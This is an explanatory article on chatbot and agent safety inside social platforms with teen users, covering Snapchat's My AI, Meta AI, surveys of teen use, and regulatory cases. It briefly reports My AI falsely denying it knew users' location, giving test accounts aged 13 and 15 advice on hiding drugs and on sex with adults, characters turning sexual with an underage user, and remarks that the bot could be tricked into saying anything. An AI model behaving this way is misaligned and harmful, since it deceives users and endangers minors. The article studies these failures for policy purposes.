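# Safety design for AI chatbots and agents inside social platforms used by adults and minors

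## What changes when a chatbot sits inside a social network?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Many people met the current kind in late 2022 as a separate product, ChatGPT, with its own website and later its own app. Since 2023 the companies behind the large social platforms have built chatbots into the apps where people already talk to each other. Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, has My AI. Meta has put its chatbot, Meta AI, into Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger, and X has Grok. Adults and minors use these apps side by side, often in the same conversations. (A minor is anyone under 18, a teen is 13 to 17, and a child is under 13.)

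A chatbot inside a social network uses much the same technology as one outside it, but the platform has a list of each user's friends, a large stock of personal data and an audience for whatever the chatbot produces. It can also put the chatbot in front of people who never looked for one. Safety design on such a platform therefore covers much more than the wording of replies.

### Some terms

A platform's social graph is its record of who is connected to whom through friendships, follows, messages and groups. When members of a swimming club share a group chat, the platform can infer that they know one another, and it may suggest one member's cousin to the others as a friend.

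A surface is any part of an app where a chatbot or its output can appear, such as search, the feed, direct messages or a group chat. The surface determines who can see the chatbot's answer. Someone who uses the search bar to ask about a rash sees the answer alone, but if they ask in their swimming club's group chat, the other members can see it too.

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, accounts or characters each user sees. For example, someone who watches three videos about baking bread might find a fourth at the top of their feed the next morning. Until 2023, talk of AI in consumer apps was mostly about this kind of ranking, according to Platformer's *The synthetic social network is coming* (September 2023).

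An AI assistant is a general chatbot that the platform runs under its own name. In an example from Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023), friends in a group chat choose a hiking trail from options that Meta AI posts there. An AI character is a chatbot with a persona. The platform or a user creates it, and other people can find it and talk to it. One of Meta's first was Bru, which had the face of the American football player Tom Brady and debated sports with users.

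An agent is a chatbot that can also act for the user. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses email to explain the difference. A chatbot helps someone draft a reply to a colleague, while an agent can read the colleague's message, work out an answer and send it. Meta's agent, Muse, can also turn a recipe video that a user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, according to the company's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or buys anything.

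All of these run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The platform's software assembles that text from standing instructions, the user's latest message and perhaps the user's age and some earlier messages. It can also block the model's output, store it or post it where others will read it. Sometimes two companies share the work. OpenAI supplied the model behind My AI at its launch, and Snap, which runs Snapchat, worked with OpenAI to make it match the app's tone and follow its safety guidelines, according to Digiday's *With Snapchat and Meta's new tools, generative AI enters the social media*.

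### One 14-year-old's path

Ella is a fictional 14-year-old on a fictional social network that combines features real ones have had. At most points as she uses it, the platform has made the important decisions before the language model generates any text.

Ella installs the app because her class has a group chat there. The sign-up page asks for her birthday, and she enters the real one. The platform decides what to ask, whether to check the answer and which settings follow from it. The language model isn't involved yet, but its later replies may depend on that date. In April 2023 Snap introduced an age signal, which *SPS 2023* (2023) describes as using the account's birthdate so that My AI considers the person's age. If a user entered a false birthday, the signal would be based on the wrong age.

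Next she opens her list of chats and finds the chatbot at the top. Fortune (2023) reported that Snap pinned My AI above conversations with friends when it released the chatbot to all users. The platform decides the chatbot's place on the screen, its name, its cartoon face and whether users can remove it, while the model generates at most a greeting.

A few days later the app suggests a character, a sarcastic older brother who talks about video games. Ella follows several gaming accounts, and the recommender system has ranked this character high for her. A user she doesn't know wrote the persona, and the language model that will play it doesn't run until she taps the suggestion. The platform decides whether strangers may publish characters at all, which ones a 14-year-old may see, and how heavily to promote them. Character.AI, a service built around such characters, offers more than 10 million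 made by users, and it has had new characters email people to draw them further into the catalogue, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026).

Ella asks the chatbot persona about a game, then about her maths homework, and on Thursday about a friend who has stopped answering her. In October 2026, the Dutch foundation SOMI sketched a similar progression in *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend*, in which a 13-year-old starts with small talk about the weekend and is soon telling My AI about a broken friendship. The language model matters most at this step because it determines the wording of the reply, and therefore whether the reply flatters Ella, points her to a parent or misses the one serious line in a joking message. The platform supplies the persona's instructions, chooses which topics to filter and decides what happens after an alarming message.

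Instructions and data from the platform do not guarantee a chatbot's output. Fortune (2023) reported that My AI gave replies denying any knowledge of users' location, although it had access to that information. Snap said that 99.5% of My AI's responses followed its community guidelines. Subscribers were then sending nearly 2 million messages a day, and the chatbot had not yet been released to other users. If each message drew one reply, roughly 10,000 replies a day broke the guidelines. The average also does not show who received those replies. *Parents and therapists worried about teen social media addiction* (Sternlicht, 2023) reports that when Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post tested My AI as a 13-year-old and as a 15-year-old, it frequently engaged in inappropriate conversations about sex and drugs.

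After Ella closes the app, the platform still has a written record of her quarrel. The company that runs it decides how long to keep the text, which staff may read it and what else to use it for. In *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), Snap told the chatbot's first users that it would store all conversations and might review them, and asked them not to share secrets. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If the older brother brings up the quarrel on Monday, the platform's software has saved the conversation, or a summary of it, and added it to the text that the model receives. The company decides whether to keep such a summary, even if the model selects the details.

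Two months later Ella wants an account that her parents don't know about. She signs up again on the same phone and gives her age as 19. Her teen settings may carry over if the platform recognises the phone, sees the same friends reappear within days, or estimates from her behaviour that she is younger than she claims. Meta announced in November 2026 that it was extending age estimation to Instagram accounts worldwide, including those with adult birth dates, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide*. If the platform doesn't detect that she is a minor, Ella gets the adult catalogue of characters and no link to a parent, and the language model has 19 as her age. The model may detect that she is younger from what she writes, such as a mention of ninth grade, but it has no access to her other account unless the platform passes that information on.

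### The stand-alone app, and what the network does better

A person has to hear about a stand-alone chatbot, find it and open it. The app has no friend list, so it cannot suggest characters based on which ones a user's classmates talk to, and nobody else sees the replies unless the user shares them.

That extra effort keeps people out, including some who would benefit from a chatbot. *Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) describes a menstrual-health chatbot designed with college women in Lahore, Pakistan. The researchers put it on WhatsApp because the women relied on platforms with subsidised data, and a separate app might never have reached them. The same easy access also puts a chatbot in front of a 14-year-old who had no plan to use one.

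The two types overlap. Character.AI has its own app and website, but *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) treats it as both a chatbot site and a social media site because its users make chatbots and talk to those made by others.

A social network should be safer than a stand-alone app in some respects, because it can have far more evidence of a user's age. A new stand-alone app has only a typed birthday and the user's conversations, while a social platform may have years of posts, the stated ages of the user's friends and messages wishing her a happy fourteenth birthday. OpenAI planned to err on the side of caution by giving people the teen version of ChatGPT whenever their age was unclear, according to ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*.

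Networks also have reporting and parental supervision tools that predate the chatbot. Snapchat users can press and hold on a My AI reply to send feedback, and Snap can temporarily cut off people who misuse it. Meta already let parents supervise teens' accounts, and in October 2026 it added controls to its Meta AI app that show parents the topics a teen has asked about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). These tools help only once the company connects them to the chatbot, and companies have not always done that before announcing a wide release. When Snap announced My AI for all users, it was still preparing to include the chatbot in Family Center, its tool for parents.

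### Why one setting fails a mixed audience

Suppose a company gives its chatbot one set of rules for all users, and a 40-year-old man asks it for a cocktail recipe and then for help with a love scene in his novel. Rules strict enough for an 11-year-old who lied about her age would refuse both requests, while rules that suit him would also let the chatbot write the love scene for her. A compromise would still refuse some of his reasonable requests and produce some content she should not read.

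People of different ages also interpret the same signals differently. Elizabeth Adams, a child psychiatrist who founded a company that makes an AI reading coach, told Sternlicht that she asked her nine-year-old daughter why Meta's character with the face of the model Kendall Jenner was named Billie. The girl guessed that Jenner didn't want people to know it was her. This is only one child's answer, but an adult would probably take the invented name as a sign that Billie is fictional rather than as a disguise for Jenner.

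Companies have moved towards separate settings for adults and teens. Quartz's *Instagram will let parents block their kids from talking to 'AI characters'* reported that in October 2025 Meta adopted the standard of a PG-13 film for its AI's replies to teens. PG-13 is an American rating that cautions parents of children under 13. Separate settings remove the need for a compromise, but they only work if the platform sorts users by age correctly. A platform that gets ages wrong gives a 14-year-old the adult chatbot or needlessly restricts a 30-year-old. Separate settings also don't help much in a group chat that includes a 14-year-old and her uncle, because both read the same reply.

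### From My AI to Muse

Snap launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and announced its release to everyone on 19 April. That September Meta began testing Meta AI and 28 characters in the United States. The characters had Facebook and Instagram profiles, and people messaged them in the same inbox as their friends. By November TikTok was testing a chatbot called Tako. In July 2024 Meta opened AI Studio, which Meta (2024) said let anyone create and discover characters.

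The larger restrictions on minors came later. Character.AI barred them from open-ended chat in November 2025. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that Meta promised parents more control over AI characters in October 2025, then paused teens' access to them worldwide in January 2026. The pause covers users who say they are teens and those Meta suspects are teens, but both groups can still use the Meta AI assistant, according to an update to Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025).

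In August 2026, Meta ended the creation and editing of characters in AI Studio but kept existing characters running, saying it was shifting effort to products that use its newer model, Muse Spark. The same month, OpenAI released a separate ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17 (Slashdot, *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'*, 2026). On 26 August, Meta announced a settlement with 51 attorneys general of US states, territories and the District of Columbia (Meta, *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026).

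In the same year, Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026) introduced agents that businesses can run on WhatsApp to deal with customers. Muse, an agent available in its own app and in WhatsApp, followed on 8 September for people aged 18 and over in the United States. By mid-November it was also available in Canada, Japan and Singapore. The age limit has not ended concern about minors. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* likened Muse to a customizable toy, and child-safety campaigners told the magazine that Muse and a planned keychain version create severe risks for children and teenagers.

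## What do studies show about young people's use of chatbots?

Roughly two-thirds of American teens use AI chatbots, and about three in ten use one every day. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports these figures from an online survey of 1,458 teens, which the nonpartisan Pew Research Center ran between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Pew asked about chatbots "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". Among 13- and 14-year-olds, 57% used one, compared with 68% of 15- to 17-year-olds.

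Teens use chatbots mainly to find information, get help with schoolwork and have fun. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports survey results showing that 57% of all teens had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Only 16% had used one for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice. The share who had used one for emotional support or advice was 21% among Black teens, 13% among Hispanic teens and 8% among White teens.

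Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, surveyed 1,204 minors aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Two-thirds had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Among the minors who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, but only 5% did so daily. When asked whom they would turn to first with such problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

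The 37% figure seems hard to reconcile with Pew's 12%, even considering that the 37% excludes minors who never use AI. Differences in wording may explain much of the gap. For example, a girl who asks a chatbot what to text an angry friend has discussed a personal problem, but she might not call the answer emotional support.

British figures are in the same range as Pew's. In May 2026, the UK media regulator Ofcom published research on minors' media use, which it introduced in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026). DIGIT reported that, in this research, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds used AI and 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". If the 11% refers only to AI users, it is about 6% of the whole age group.

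### Why 72% and 13% can describe the same teens

The best-known figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teens in April and May 2025, which found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), called this "mainstream teen behavior".

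The 72% figure includes every teen who gave an answer other than "never" when asked, "How often do you interact with AI companions?" A teen who tried a companion once therefore counts the same as one who talks to a companion every night. About 52% of the teens surveyed used a companion at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. Daily users were thus fewer than one in five of the teens who had ever used a companion.

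Robb and Mann also defined companions broadly. They told respondents that companions are "like digital friends or characters" and that the survey was not about homework helpers, but that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. According to Education Week (2025), Robb wondered whether some teens had confused companions with general chatbots, though he thought the true number was probably still large.

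Pew's survey supports his doubt. A companion is a kind of chatbot, so the share of teens who have used a companion cannot be larger than the share who have used any chatbot. Yet several months later, Pew found only 64% using any chatbot. Differences between the samples may explain part of this. Pew drew its teens from a panel that Ipsos recruits mainly by random sampling of home addresses. According to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 341 of Common Sense's 1,060 teens came from a panel without random recruitment. Still, the most likely explanation is that many teens answered the companion question with ChatGPT in mind.

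An Australian survey got a very different result by asking about AI assistants and AI companions separately. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, questioned 1,950 minors aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. *Talking to machines* reports that 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% an AI companion. Including 10- to 12-year-olds could hardly explain the gap between 72% and 8%. The 8% figure is also close to Pew's finding that 9% of American teens use Character.AI.

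| Measure | Group | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has ever used an AI companion, broadly defined | US teens, spring 2025 | 72% | Robb and Mann |
| Uses one at least a few times a month | US teens, spring 2025 | 52% | Robb and Mann |
| Uses one daily | US teens, spring 2025 | 13% | Robb and Mann |
| Uses any AI chatbot | US teens, autumn 2025 | 64% | Faverio and Sidoti |
| Has used a chatbot for casual conversation | US teens, autumn 2025 | 16% | McClain and colleagues |
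| Has used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | US teens, autumn 2025 | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
| Uses Character.AI | US teens, autumn 2025 | 9% | Faverio and Sidoti |
| Has used an AI companion, as distinct from an assistant | Australians aged 10 to 17, early 2026 | 8% | eSafety Commissioner |

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for the Virginia legislature, supports the broad definition. It argues that policy should not separate companions from general chatbots used for companionship, because the same technology and design features create the risk in both. On that view the Australian 8% is too low, because a boy who confides in ChatGPT every night may be counted only as an assistant user. The best measure would combine purpose with frequency, such as the share of teens who talk to any chatbot about their feelings at least weekly. Common Sense's 2026 survey comes close to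 this, with 13% of minors who use AI discussing feelings or personal problems with it at least once a week, or about 11% of all those aged 9 to 17.

### Inside a social app or outside it

None of those figures separates chatbots inside social networks from stand-alone ones. Pew asked about six chatbots by name, including Meta AI, which 20% of teens used. Meta AI is available in its own app and in Meta's social apps, such as Instagram and WhatsApp, but the published results do not separate these uses. The six did not include Snapchat's My AI or X's Grok, although 55% of teens used Snapchat and 16% used X.

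Windows Report's *Kids Are Using AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* cites British survey figures from Internet Matters, an online-safety organisation. Among young users, 31% used My AI, a chatbot inside a messaging app, compared with 32% for Google's Gemini and 43% for ChatGPT.

Few young people seem to use a social platform's chatbot as their main AI tool, however. When Common Sense asked American minors in 2026 which AI tool they used most, only 2% named one from a social platform, such as Meta's, Snapchat's or Grok, while 40% named ChatGPT. The two surveys are compatible if many young people try the chatbot in their social app but regularly use another. However, the surveys come from different countries, and people who ask Meta AI something through Instagram's search bar may not think of it as an AI tool.

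Surveys of users also leave out people who only read a chatbot's replies to others. If one member of a class group chat asks Meta AI a question and 25 classmates read the reply, a survey about use would probably count only the person who asked.

Monitoring software on a young person's device can record activity that surveys miss. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2025) points out that a questionnaire can ask about only a small number of services, while monitoring also captures rarely used ones. However, most participants had the software on only one device, and the study excluded games consoles. A record of which apps a girl opened would show that she spent 20 minutes in Snapchat, but not whether she was writing to My AI or to her cousin.

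### Benefits and harms that young people report

Of the 758 companion users in Robb and Mann's survey, 39% had used a social skill in real life that they had practised with a companion, most often starting a conversation. Girls reported this more often than boys (45% to 34%). Twelve percent valued being able to say things they wouldn't tell friends or family. About a third (34%) had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, though most of them only once or twice. A quarter had shared private information such as their real name, location or secrets.

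A third of the users had discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. Whether this was harmful or beneficial depends on what they would have done otherwise, which the survey did not establish. For example, a 15-year-old who asks a chatbot about his drinking loses something if he would otherwise have talked to his older sister, but may benefit if he would have told nobody.

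Few teens appear to have replaced their friends with AI companions. Of the companion users, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% did the reverse. Two-thirds of all the teens found conversations with companions less satisfying than those with real friends.

The findings are more worrying for young people who already have difficulties. In Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025), 35% of young chatbot users said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, compared with 50% of vulnerable users. One in eight used chatbots because they had no one else to talk to. The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI* reports that this was true of nearly a quarter of vulnerable users, whom it describes as those with special educational needs or health challenges. A chatbot may be all these users have to talk to late at night, which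 makes it valuable to them but also makes a bad reply more dangerous.

In Common Sense's 2026 survey, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 had seen a chatbot produce something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of them told a trusted adult the last time it happened. Among minors in the survey who sometimes or often felt lonely and had discussed their feelings with AI, 48% had received information from a chatbot about where to find mental health support.

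These findings depend on what young people notice, remember and are willing to tell a researcher. Robb and Mann caution that teens may not recognise inappropriate content as a problem, so the share who received it could be higher than the 34% who felt uncomfortable. Teens may also hold back because researchers usually reach them through their parents, as Pew did. Parents' answers are a poor substitute for teens' own. In Pew's survey, 51% of parents said their teen used chatbots and 28% weren't sure, while 64% of teens said they used them.

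Pew's response rate was 45% among the panel members it invited, but 1.2% after accounting for everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or had left it. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, race and income, but weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured, for instance if families with a teen in crisis are less likely to fill in questionnaires.

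### What Reddit users describe

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, searched Reddit, a site of public discussion forums, for accounts that describe heavy chatbot use more fully than percentages can. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 forums and used keywords to narrow them to 9,884 candidates. A language model then estimated from each post's text whether its writer was probably aged 13 to 17. The researchers told the model to treat a stated age as strong evidence, mentions of teachers or exams as supporting evidence, and slang as weak evidence.

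This left 6,511 posts. The researchers removed duplicates, deleted posts and very short ones, and then extracted quotations on distinct ideas or events. The final collection held 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teen-relevant were labelled correctly, but the model missed about a quarter of the teen-relevant posts. Nobody verified the authors' ages.

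Several of the accounts describe chatbots helping users. One user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, which felt less awkward than trying them with a person, and came to understand their gender better. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings. A third found it easier to describe panic through a roleplay scene than to explain it directly.

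Other users describe losing control. One used a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Some reported that characters became sexual against their wishes, in one case after the user had said they were underage. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real. A common safeguard, reminding users that a chatbot is not a person, would have told this user nothing new.

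The researchers sorted the quotations into overlapping themes. Guilt, stigma, trouble at school and loss of control appeared in 1,730 posts, or 44% of the total, and emotional support and companionship in 1,553. The 44% is a share of the collected posts and can't show how common these problems are among teens who use companions. The researchers were looking for overreliance and selected posts accordingly. Their keyword search gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and their instructions for extracting quotations favoured dependence and difficulty stopping. People also choose whether to post, and someone who chats casually with a character and then forgets about it has little reason to write about it on Reddit.

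Namvarpour and colleagues describe a range of experiences but do not estimate how common each one is. They label the posts they quote as being about Character.AI, Replika, ChatGPT or Janitor AI, none of which is a social network's built-in assistant. The posts therefore offer little evidence about whether people become as attached to built-in assistants such as My AI or Meta AI.

### Loneliness and dependence

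In Common Sense's 2026 survey, 54% of minors who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Each group had roughly 300 young people, so the gap of 21 percentage points is too large to be explained by chance. The difference in happiness was smaller, with daily users averaging 7.9 on a scale from 0 to 10 and those who never used AI averaging 8.5.

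Common Sense warns against inferring causation from these numbers. AI use might make young people lonelier, or lonely young people might turn to AI. Another factor, such as age, might also raise both. Daily AI use was 30% among 16- and 17-year-olds and 17% among those aged 9 to 12. If older teens are also lonelier, some of the gap would appear even if AI had no effect on loneliness.

The comparison is also limited because it counts search summaries, image generators and writing aids such as Grammarly as "AI". A 16-year-old who checks her spelling with Grammarly every evening is therefore a daily user. The results on emotional use are more relevant to companion chatbots. Among AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes, 45% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. The figures were 48% for young people who found it hard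 to make friends and 31% for those who found it easy. These results are consistent with loneliness leading people to chatbots, but they do not rule out chatbot use making people lonelier.

The survey's measure of dependence needs similar care. Minors counted as showing a sign of dependence if they would find a month without AI hard, struggled with homework when they couldn't use AI, or sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. At least one of these applied to 29% of AI users and 52% of daily users. But many people would find a month without a calculator or a map app hard, and they wouldn't be clinically dependent. Feeling better understood by AI is probably the most worrying sign, and it applied to 11% of AI users and 22% of those who had a hard time making friends.

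Researchers could learn more by following the same teens over time, measuring loneliness in September, chatbot use over the winter and loneliness again in spring. They could also run an experiment that randomly assigns teens to different versions of a chatbot, but few ethics boards would let them give lonely 13-year-olds a companion designed to prolong conversations. Namvarpour and colleagues call for long-term studies of teens with verified ages. The JCOTS study found little evidence to support general claims about which design features cause emotional harm, and only limited scientific evidence about minors.

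Figures from adults can't fill that gap. JCOTS cites a Pew finding that 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, but the figure doesn't measure how such use affects them, let alone how it affects a 14-year-old who is still learning how friendships work.

### What deaths and lawsuits can show

Much of the public debate about chatbots and suicide rests on individual cases. Robb and Mann cite the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become emotionally attached to an AI companion. JCOTS reports that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, and that the New York Times had documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use within about a year. Those cases involve people of various ages.

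Lawsuits can produce evidence that surveys can't. Chat records may show exactly what a user wrote, what the chatbot replied and whether it ever suggested outside help. Internal documents may show what the company knew and which safeguards it had considered. If the records show that a chatbot encouraged a teen to hide suicidal thoughts from his parents, engineers have a specific failure to fix, whether or not the chatbot caused his death.

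Cause is harder to establish. A teen in such a case may also have been depressed, bullied or in trouble at school, and no record shows what he would have done without the chatbot. The complaint that opens a lawsuit contains one side's allegations, and many suits settle before a court decides whether they are true. Even if a jury reasonably found that a chatbot contributed to a particular death, researchers could not infer from that verdict whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides among all teens.

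Most teens use chatbots, so the fact that a teen who died by suicide had used one is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death. If chatbots had no effect on suicide and users had the same risk as non-users, then based on Pew's figures, about 64% of the American teens who died by suicide would still have been chatbot users, and some would have told a chatbot how they felt.

Harmful conversations are also more likely to become public than helpful ones. The parents of a teen who died may sue, and a newspaper may report it, but a teen who called a helpline because a chatbot gave her the number has no reason to go to court, and her parents may never hear about it. The companies are much better placed to count both kinds of conversation, but JCOTS found a lack of incident reporting and of independent, verifiable safety testing for commercial chatbots.

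## How do minors come across the chatbot?

Snapchat's My AI is the best documented of the chatbots that social platforms have made available to minors, because regulators in Britain and the United States have examined how Snap released it.

### My AI at the top of the chat list

Snap first considered adding a chatbot like My AI in January 2023 and released My AI to subscribers of Snapchat+, its paid service, less than two months later. This timeline comes from the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

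Snap sometimes uses Snapchat+ to test how its keenest users respond to new features, and many of those users are teens. While only subscribers had My AI, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35.5% of its daily users in the UK, compared with about 14.5% of all daily Snapchat users there in 2024. The earliest and least tested version of the chatbot therefore had a much younger audience than Snapchat as a whole.

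Snap pinned My AI above users' conversations with friends and switched it on for everyone, according to a lawsuit by the Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025). In November 2023, users who didn't pay for Snapchat+ still couldn't unpin it. By June 2025, users could unpin My AI or clear its conversations, but Utah alleges that they couldn't remove it from the app.

Users did not choose to have My AI in their chat lists, although they could choose whether to write to it. A 13-year-old who never wrote to it still saw it whenever she opened her chats to message a friend. In its submissions to the ICO, Snap called My AI "off by default" because it collected data only from people who used it, which is a fair description of the data collection. Snap could have let users choose whether to see the chatbot by leaving it out of the chat list until they added it.

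In 2023 Microsoft, which supplies advertising for My AI, estimated that 150 million people had sent the chatbot nearly 10 billion messages, an average of about 67 each. Nobody outside Snap can tell how many of them would have looked for My AI if it hadn't been at the top of their screens. Snap could find out by leaving it off the chat list for some new accounts and comparing how many of them use it with how many other new accounts do.

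### Tests with teen accounts

In tests the Washington Post published in March 2023, My AI advised a user posing as a 15-year-old on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent and gave a user posing as a 13-year-old suggestions about having sex with an adult, according to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection. Snap responded publicly that the technology was experimental. Five weeks after the article appeared, it released My AI to everyone.

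Utah's investigators tested My AI before the state sued Snap in June 2025. In one test, the tester gave an age of 12 and then corrected it to 8. Snapchat's minimum age is 13, but My AI went on to ask what the user liked to do for fun. In another test, it suggested ways for a 15-year-old to flirt with her adult teacher. The investigators also found that restarting the app let them use My AI without pressing "okay" on the disclaimer that Snap shows to new users.

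The investigators were looking for failures, so their results can't show how often ordinary teens encountered them. The conversation with a tester posing as an 8-year-old is still strong evidence of a gap, because the tester used no tricks. When a child types that she is 8, the platform has a reason to stop the chat and check her account.

### The British investigation

Snap met the ICO on 20 April 2023, the day after it released My AI to all UK users. The regulator then asked for Snap's data protection impact assessment, in which a company must describe a risky use of personal data before it begins, identify what could go wrong and explain how it will reduce the risks. Snap at first declined to share the assessment, calling it a "live document", but handed it over after a formal demand. The first version dated from three days before My AI was first released.

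In October 2023 the Information Commissioner provisionally found that Snap's risk assessments of its chatbot broke UK law. They did not clearly explain how Snap used people's messages for advertising, or consider whether a chatbot would draw out more sensitive information than a search box. The two versions Snap wrote before the general release described the risks as greater for teens but listed no extra protection for them.

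Four successive versions of Snap's assessment rated the remaining risk to teens as "high" and marked it as accepted. A company that expects a high risk to remain must consult the regulator before it goes ahead, and Snap had not done so. The Commissioner proposed to stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate assessment.

Snap replied that "high" was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that Snap had rated the risk to teens as medium at meetings just before the launch, and that staff had then carried the wrong word from one version to the next. The Commissioner accepted the explanation but noted that Snap had repeated an important error four times despite describing its process as rigorous.

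Snap wrote a fifth, much longer assessment, with measures specifically for teens. My AI would use the lower of the user's stated age and the age Snap had inferred. A notice would tell teens to speak to an adult if they were unsure about a reply. Parents could see whether their teen was using My AI, and by February 2024 they could turn it off. The Commissioner closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) told other companies to deal with such risks before bringing a product to market.

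The decision settled only whether Snap had assessed the risks properly and whether it should have consulted the regulator. The Commissioner declined to endorse Snap's conclusions, including that users would probably be "more tentative" with My AI than with older online services. In the same assessment, Snap warned that teens might overshare with My AI or rely on it too much, which could leave them isolated or lonely.

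Snap's assessment listed My AI's fixed place in the chat list as a risk, but only because users who never wrote to the chatbot might wrongly believe that Snap was processing their data. Neither Snap nor the Commissioner considered the placement in terms of who may approach a 13-year-old, and the decision did not require Snap to move the chatbot.

### The federal referral and the state lawsuits

On 16 January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's My AI to the Justice Department. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) says the case began with a check on whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement, which gave the agency "reason to believe Snap is violating or is about to violate the law". The statement mentions risks and harms to young users but doesn't describe them. Bloomberg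 Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) says the FTC must go through the Justice Department when a company has violated a settlement or the agency wants civil penalties.

MediaPost's *Snap's My AI Poses Risk To Young Users, FTC Alleges* reports that the three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral and the two Republicans stayed away from the meeting. One of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, who was about to become head of the agency, argued that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment and promised a fuller statement if the Justice Department filed it. A Snap spokesperson told ConsumerAffairs that the complaint was based on inaccuracies. The FTC had not published the complaint, so outsiders could not check its allegations or Snap's reply.

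Snap sued Utah's attorney general in federal court on 19 June 2025 to try to prevent a state lawsuit, which Utah filed in state court on 30 June. Snap's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) argues that Utah was trying to force age checks on the company after a federal judge had provisionally blocked a state law requiring them. It also relies on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. That argument seems weaker for My AI than for the rest of Snapchat, because My AI's replies come from Snap's own product rather than another user.

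Utah first filed its complaint with many passages blacked out. After most of them became public, Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit unredacted* reported that senior engineering managers at Snap had called the release of My AI "reckless" because the chatbot had not been tested enough. Employees had also warned that people could trick it "into saying just about anything". These remarks are evidence that some of the people building My AI thought it was not ready, though the state selected them and Snap may have others that make its decision look better.

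Snap told TechBuzz News (2025) that it had built safety and privacy features into its service from the start. In its federal complaint, Snap points out that parents can stop My AI from responding to their teen.

Other states have since sued Snap. Arkansas is suing over an "untested My AI chatbot", disappearing messages and other features, according to the Arkansas Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Griffin Sues Snap, Inc. for Putting Minors at Risk*. Pennsylvania sued in August 2026, accusing Snap of failing to protect children from compulsive use of the app. Snap answered that the allegations "fundamentally misrepresent our platform and our approach to teen safety", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

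West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of rushing My AI to minors after a short trial on subscribers, thousands of them teens. Most of the complaint concerns other dangers on Snapchat, especially sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate pictures. The state wants penalties and court-ordered safety changes. *AG Sues Snapchat, Promotes Shield Initiative* (Douglas, 2026) describes the suit as part of a longer campaign by the state's attorney general against social media companies.

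### Search bars, directories, links and famous faces

Meta put its assistant in the search bars of its apps and at the top of Messenger's chat list. Fortune (2024) reported in May that some Facebook users were complaining and asking how to turn it off. Someone who types a classmate's name into a search bar may not want a chatbot's answer. Meta could let her choose by showing ordinary results first and putting the assistant behind a separate button.

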